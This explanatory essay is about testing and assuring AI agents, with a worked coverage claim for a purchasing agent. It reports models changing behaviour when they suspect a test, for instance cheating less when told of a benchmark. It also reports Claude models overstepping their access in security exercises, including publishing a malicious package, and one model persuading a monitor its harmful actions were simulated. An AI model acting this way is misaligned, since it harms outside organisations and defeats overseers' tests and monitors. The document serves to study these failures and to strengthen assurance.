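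The researchers used a language model to simulate tools, and a natural extension would be to have one simulate the other agents. The simulated agents would need to be checked against the real ones, because an agent that is more patient or honest in simulation than in reality would make the group look safer than it is.

### Models that notice tests

Language models can recognise that they are being tested even when no one intended them to, which is called evaluation awareness. This recognition may appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its internal state. A driving system may behave differently in a simulator because the images are poor, but not because it detects a test. The closest precedent in the car industry is Volkswagen's diesel software, which people deliberately programmed to recognise emissions tests.

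Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways, using GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8%, in alignment tests | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how others will oversee or grade it | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

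Simulated deployments were within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations on all three measures. This is a considerable advantage of using real messages, since the separate copy recognised the conventional tests mostly by obvious features such as exam-style questions. However, the first measure shows only that a model can recognise a test when asked, not that it did so while working.

Newer models appear to notice more often that they are being tested. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Anthropic also looked for signs of awareness inside the model, and its audits found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.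 In a LessWrong post that cites these figures, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

This is a good objection, because awareness biases a test only if it changes behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% of the time when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 90% of tests and 5% of real uses, it will misbehave in 1.9% of tests and about 9.6% of real uses. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1.9% estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use.

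The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's agent safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate. A model may therefore fail a safety test because it has guessed that the test measures something else.

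In a small experiment, an Anthropic model cheated less when told it was being tested, which is the more worrying direction for such an effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% to 53%). The work covers a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. It may not contradict the OpenAI result, because the added line also hints at what is being tested.

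The bias can go either way and can change from one version of a model to the next, so no fixed correction will turn a test result into a rate for actual use. Deployment simulation largely avoids this problem, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now lists it among the company's methods. But it has a related weakness, because graders identify many kinds of misalignment by reading the model's reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring work are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. If a new model's reasoning reveals less, its forecast rate of deception could fall while its actual rate stays the same.

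### Tests that reached real systems

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

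In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that everything was a simulation. Anthropic at first took such statements more or less at face value, but later decided that it should not have.

Anthropic's researchers tested whether the stated belief mattered by restarting the model from points in the record and changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised its target was a real company but attacked anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped after it realised its surroundings were real, but carried on in most reruns.

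AISI had a separate incident in July 2026, during an exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

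Testers have sometimes had reason to discount bad behaviour in a simulation, on the grounds that the model knew nothing was at stake. These incidents make discounting it hard to defend. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The incidents also exposed a gap in Anthropic's test scenarios. Anthropic had never tested models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Replaying ordinary chats would probably not have helped, because the runs lasted 10 to 34 hours and the models worked without their usual safeguards.

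Anthropic has since added such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. This makes the 30% hard to interpret, because the newer models might behave better on a real system or might again convince themselves that it was simulated.

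Each of Anthropic's four incidents involved a single copy of a model, so they are not evidence about coordination between agents. One follow-up test is more relevant because it had models read an agent's reasoning. Anthropic gave the incident records to monitoring models that look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitors caught every incident they were tested on except the one with Mythos 5. They missed that one because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated and no one was being harmed.

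## What would a sound coverage claim for interacting agents have to show?

The purchasing agent discussed earlier buys office supplies for up to €5,000 an order. A finance agent makes the payments, and a manager approves any above €1,000. The purchasing agent negotiates about 10,000 times a month with the sales agents of 40 approved suppliers, and the software allows one payment of up to €1,000 per negotiation without approval. The company wants to claim that unauthorised payments, meaning those that break its purchasing rules, will be rare enough to accept.

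Before release, it runs 3,000 simulated negotiations, drawn at random from recent logs of the agent's previous version. The simulation leaves out the manager. It counts the payments that agents make or request in violation of the rules, and finds none. These figures are invented, but we can use them to work out what each of the five premises would require.

### A correct domain and a complete list

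The written domain has to match the running system. A policy may give the purchasing agent read-only access to the supplier database while its login also lets it make changes, so the company has to inspect the actual permissions of each agent and of the whole group. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one agent that retrieves data, another that constructs a transaction and a third that submits it. If the written domain omits even one route to a payment, the premise that it matches the system is false.

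The company can collect most of this evidence about its own agents, but it may never see the suppliers' models or instructions. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version of this problem, in which carmakers have to vouch for language models that other companies trained. A carmaker can at least test a model before choosing it. When the researchers gave each of four models 30 spoken driving commands, one model refused an instruction to stop.

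To list the categories, the company can start from a graph of which tools each agent can use and which agents it can hand work to, then add known negotiation failures. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) lists several, such as accepting a price beyond the agent's own limit or acting after the negotiation has ended. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) adds buyers that reveal their budget and then overpay, and negotiations that drag on because the buyer won't reject the deal.

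These failures can all occur within one negotiation. *Parallelism or Concession?* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) models a buyer that negotiates with several sellers at once for a single item and may end up with too many agreements. If five sellers each have an independent 30% chance of accepting before the deadline, there is a 47% chance that at least two accept. Each deal would look correct if its negotiation were tested alone, so a list of failures that omitted excess agreements would be incomplete.

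A list of scenarios written by a language model is not enough to show coverage. In *REGATTA* (2026), three models generated 180 test suites for business agents, each with 30 scenarios. On average, a checklist item appeared in only 34% of the suites, and 22 items appeared in none. Longer suites might do better, and so might newer models, since the strongest of the three was Claude Sonnet 4.

The company can also check the list against its logs. If reviewers sort the 3,000 logged negotiations and every one fits a category, the company can be 95% confident that unlisted situations make up less than 0.1% of such negotiations. That could still be as many as 10 a month. Current methods can therefore rule out large gaps in a list for business like last quarter's, but they can't show that the list is complete.

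### Enough tests in each category

A random sample contains few examples of rare situations, and agents may avoid the difficult ones. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where agents run a simulated shop for a year, the toughest type of honest supplier made up 11% of honest suppliers but received only 4.8% of the money spent with that group. If such suppliers accounted for 4.8% of the company's negotiations, a sample of 3,000 would include 144 negotiations with them. If none of those failed, the upper bound on their failure rate would be 2.1%, about 20 times the overall figure. An honest supplier walked away in one of 12,060 negotiations, so a sample of 3,000 from similar logs would probably contain no such case.

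The company therefore needs additional tests for rare categories. For example, 300 runs without a failure in each of ten categories would give an upper bound of 1% on each category's failure rate. The company should report these results separately from those of the random sample.

This premise would fail if an important category had too few tests or if the tests missed errors. In one of *REGATTA*'s settings, the scenarios should have detected 56% of the planted faults, but they detected only 34% when the researchers ran them. In two other settings, the scenarios detected more faults than expected.

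The company can meet most of this requirement with current methods and enough computing time, but ordinary practice falls far short of it. Xiong and colleagues examined 98 decision points in code that coordinates agents. The developers' own tests fully covered 14 and missed 62 entirely.

### Simulated results that hold in reality

To check the simulator, the company could compare its error rates with those from a trial of real negotiations in which the manager has to approve every payment. Unauthorised payments are probably too rare for this comparison, so the company would have to use a more common mistake, such as overlooking a discount. Suppose the agent makes this mistake in 30 of the 3,000 simulated negotiations (1%) and in 25 of 500 real ones (5%). The real rate is then about five times the simulated one, with a 95% interval of roughly three to eight. The company would have to assume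 that the same factor applies to unauthorised payments, which the simulator may reproduce better or worse than it does overlooked discounts.

The premise would fail if the simulated suppliers were more honest than the real ones or if the agent behaved better because it recognised the test. It can also fail when developers use the same tests to choose which version to release. In a comment on Anthropic's safety report for its Claude 4 models, nostalgebraist notes that choosing this way guarantees the released version passes most of the tests.

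Testing several versions of an agent and releasing one that passes can greatly weaken the evidence from the test. Suppose the company tries ten versions, each of which makes an unauthorised payment in 0.1% of negotiations. Each version has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 negotiations without a failure, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 40%. If the company releases that version, its clean record no longer supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below 0.1%. The company can fix this by testing the final version on new scenarios.

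Current methods give this premise the weakest support. The best comparison so far covers a chat model's single replies to people. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but its method can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

### From clean tests to monthly losses

With no failures in 3,000 simulated negotiations, the 95% upper bound is about 0.1% per negotiation, or an average of 10 unauthorised payments a month. If the simulator underestimates the real rate, the bound grows by the same factor:

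| Real rate compared with simulated rate | Bound per negotiation | Bound per month | Monthly loss if each payment is €1,000 | Clean simulations needed for a bound of 10 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.1% | 10 | €10,000 | 3,000 |
| 5 times higher | 0.5% | 50 | €50,000 | 15,000 |
| 21 times higher | 2.1% | 210 | €210,000 | 63,000 |

The factors of 5 and 21 are illustrative, taken from the upper end of the usual range and the worst case in the chat forecasts by Williams and colleagues. The error for purchasing agents could be smaller or larger.

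The calculation also treats the negotiations as independent. If failures depend mainly on which supplier's agent is on the other side, 3,000 negotiations with 40 suppliers amount to only 40 observations. Up to 7% of new suppliers could then trigger the failure, even if they resemble the existing ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) warns that automated procurement allows systematic errors to spread across many transactions.

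The manager's approval can lower the bound for large payments if someone tests the manager too. Hsu and colleagues suggest planting wrong but harmless requests among the real ones, and recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a request. If reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, the system is more autonomous in practice than its settings indicate.

Suppose the manager rejects all 60 planted requests. To be 95% confident in a combined figure, the company can use a 97.5% confidence bound for each rate. The agent then makes a forbidden request in at most 0.123% of negotiations, and the manager misses at most 6% of those requests. Multiplying the two gives an upper bound of about 0.007% of negotiations, or 0.7 large unauthorised payments a month, if the simulator is accurate.

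This doesn't help with payments of €1,000 or less, which the manager never sees. The manager may also miss more real errors than planted ones, especially if the agent explains its mistake persuasively. Workload also matters, because if a fifth of negotiations lead to a payment above €1,000, the manager has 2,000 requests to check every month, or about 100 per working day.

### How to word the claim

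A weak version would be: "All scenarios covered. The agent is safe to deploy." It names neither the scenarios nor the conditions, and no test result could prove it wrong. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that simply assert safety from claims that hold only under stated constraints. The company's evidence can support only the constrained kind:

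> This claim covers version 3 of the purchasing system, which buys office supplies for up to €5,000 an order from 40 named suppliers. A manager approves payments above €1,000. An annex lists the scenario categories. In 3,000 new simulated negotiations, drawn at random from the logs for September to November 2026, no payment or request broke the rules. The simulated violation rate is therefore below 0.1% at 95% confidence. In a trial of 500 real negotiations, a common pricing error occurred three to eight times as often as in simulation, so the company is planning for violations in up to 0.8% of real negotiations, or 80 a month. The company also ran 300 tests in each of ten rare categories. It did not test suppliers that learn from earlier deals, suppliers that collude, or more than five negotiations in parallel. The claim expires after one month, or when the company changes its own models,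 tools or permissions. If a supplier's agent changes, the claim expires for that supplier.

A reader can check each of these sentences or ask for the record behind it. In their safety argument for voice-controlled cars, Feakins, Habli and colleagues similarly mark the parts that existing solutions do not yet support.

If the company decides that 80 unauthorised payments a month are too many, it can lower the limit for unapproved payments, run more tests or release the agent more slowly.

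### After approval

The argument for a staged release is stronger here than for cars, because real negotiations quickly become better evidence than simulated ones, whereas a fleet of cars can't gather enough evidence about fatal crashes that quickly. In the 500-negotiation trial, even the pessimistic rate of 2.1% would produce only about ten forbidden requests, and the manager would see all of them. The company could then continue with full approval until it had 3,000 real negotiations without a forbidden request. That would take nine days at full volume and would support the 0.1% bound without any correction for the simulator.

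However, full approval of 3,000 negotiations would take 100 hours at two minutes each, and tired reviewers miss more problems. The simulation is still useful for showing whether the agent is good enough to start the trial.

OpenAI took similar steps with a model that can work on one task for a long time. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that the company's pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

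Once the purchasing agent is in use, monitoring should also detect situations outside the list. Software could assign each negotiation to a category and send those that fit none to a person, who would decide whether to add a category and test it. Until then, the safest response is to require approval for every payment in those negotiations.

Changes by other companies are harder to handle. If each of the 40 suppliers updates its agent four times a year, there will be about 13 changes a month. Repeating all 3,000 simulations after each change would take about 40,000 runs a month, and the company would need access to each new agent or a realistic imitation of it.

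A smaller retest may be enough when only one supplier changes its agent. The average supplier takes part in 250 negotiations a month. If 300 tests with the new agent show no failure, the bound for that supplier is 1%, or 2.5 unauthorised payments a month, before any correction for the simulator. A change to the company's own model affects every negotiation and needs the full set of tests. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) rules out counting evidence from one deployment towards another.

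The company can contractually require suppliers to announce changes to their agents, but some will forget or refuse. It could also send each supplier's agent the same test enquiries every day and look for shifts in the replies, though this check would be imperfect because replies also vary by chance. After a suspected change, the manager could approve every payment to that supplier until the retest is complete, which would add about 12 decisions per working day.

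### Proposals for recording coverage

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard record for this kind of claim, called an Agent Reliability Profile. Their September 2026 working draft was written for financial services and sponsored by MLCommons, a non-profit. Each profile covers one deployed system and describes how autonomous the agent is, where it may work, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. For systems with several agents, it also records how they communicate, who may delegate to whom, and how login credentials pass between them.

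The coverage record lists the conditions, actions, possible consequences and safeguards that testers have covered, and flags the gaps. The scenarios should include routine work, requests outside the domain, hostile inputs, tool failures and breakdowns in delegation. Each profile has minimum requirements, and failing a safety requirement blocks the profile even if the agent performs well on average.

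Assurance has three levels. At the first, the company compiles its own documents and settings. At the second, it tests the agent in its own environment. At the third, an independent assessor runs the tests. The profile's overall level is the lowest reached by any of its four parts, so independent tests of the permitted actions can't raise it above the first level if the approval process is untested.

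Profiles expire after a set period (one month in both worked examples) or after a significant change. Changes that normally void a profile include new models, new delegation paths and the removal of an important control. The list does not explicitly mention a new model at another company, so the purchasing company would have to add that itself.

The proposal would make the purchasing claim easier to inspect, but it doesn't settle how much testing is enough. The draft has no pilot results and doesn't specify how many times to repeat a test or which measures best predict real incidents.

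Other proposals measure coverage more directly. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) measures the share of 125 regulatory requirements, 25 for each of five industries, that have at least one scenario. It does the same for six types of attack. This can reveal requirements that no scenario tests, but not how reliably the agent follows the rest. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* suggests also measuring coverage of memory states, delegation structures and side effects on the agent's surroundings.

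### The dispute over safety cases

The purchasing claim and its evidence would form a small safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends such cases for the most capable AI models, partly because aviation and nuclear power already use them. According to the expert survey *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, Buhl and colleagues argue that a safety case brings different kinds of evidence together and exposes hidden assumptions. They also acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. The researcher Joshua Clymer told the survey's author that he expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking. Working on safety cases had made him consider failures too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur in deployment.

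Ryan Greenblatt makes the main argument against safety cases in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He thinks asking researchers to argue that a model is safe will bias their judgement, especially if the company would release the model anyway. He would prefer a risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides, with comments from independent reviewers.

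Greenblatt also makes the good counterargument that when evidence is scarce and companies control most of it, "no compelling evidence of risk" sounds like permission to continue, while "the company can't show that this is safe" sounds like a reason to stop. He agrees that developers should bear the burden of proof, but expects they would write bad safety cases and carry on.

The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release and conclude that a model is safe because tests found no serious problem. Aerospace engineers, by contrast, argue that an engine is safe by citing decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to identify hazards early and keep updating the case until the system is retired.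 They think Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases done badly, because a good one should gather evidence of risk throughout development.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, add that a safety case should cover the whole system in which a model works, including the people who oversee it. That supports testing the purchasing agent together with its manager and finance agent. But they concede that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise. The review of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this danger. They also accept that companies adopt safety cases because the method seems sensible, not because conclusive evidence supports it.

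Greenblatt's objection is strongest when the company would release the system regardless of what the case showed. The purchasing company has better incentives, because it would bear most of the losses and could keep requiring the manager's approval for every payment if the evidence was weak. A vendor selling the agent would have more reason to exaggerate.

A risk report can also include a safety case, which Greenblatt would accept as long as others criticise the case there. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's first risk report, calls for a section called "Risks Not Considered". For the purchasing agent, that section would list the untested situations named in the claim, and the company could pay an outside tester to look for others.
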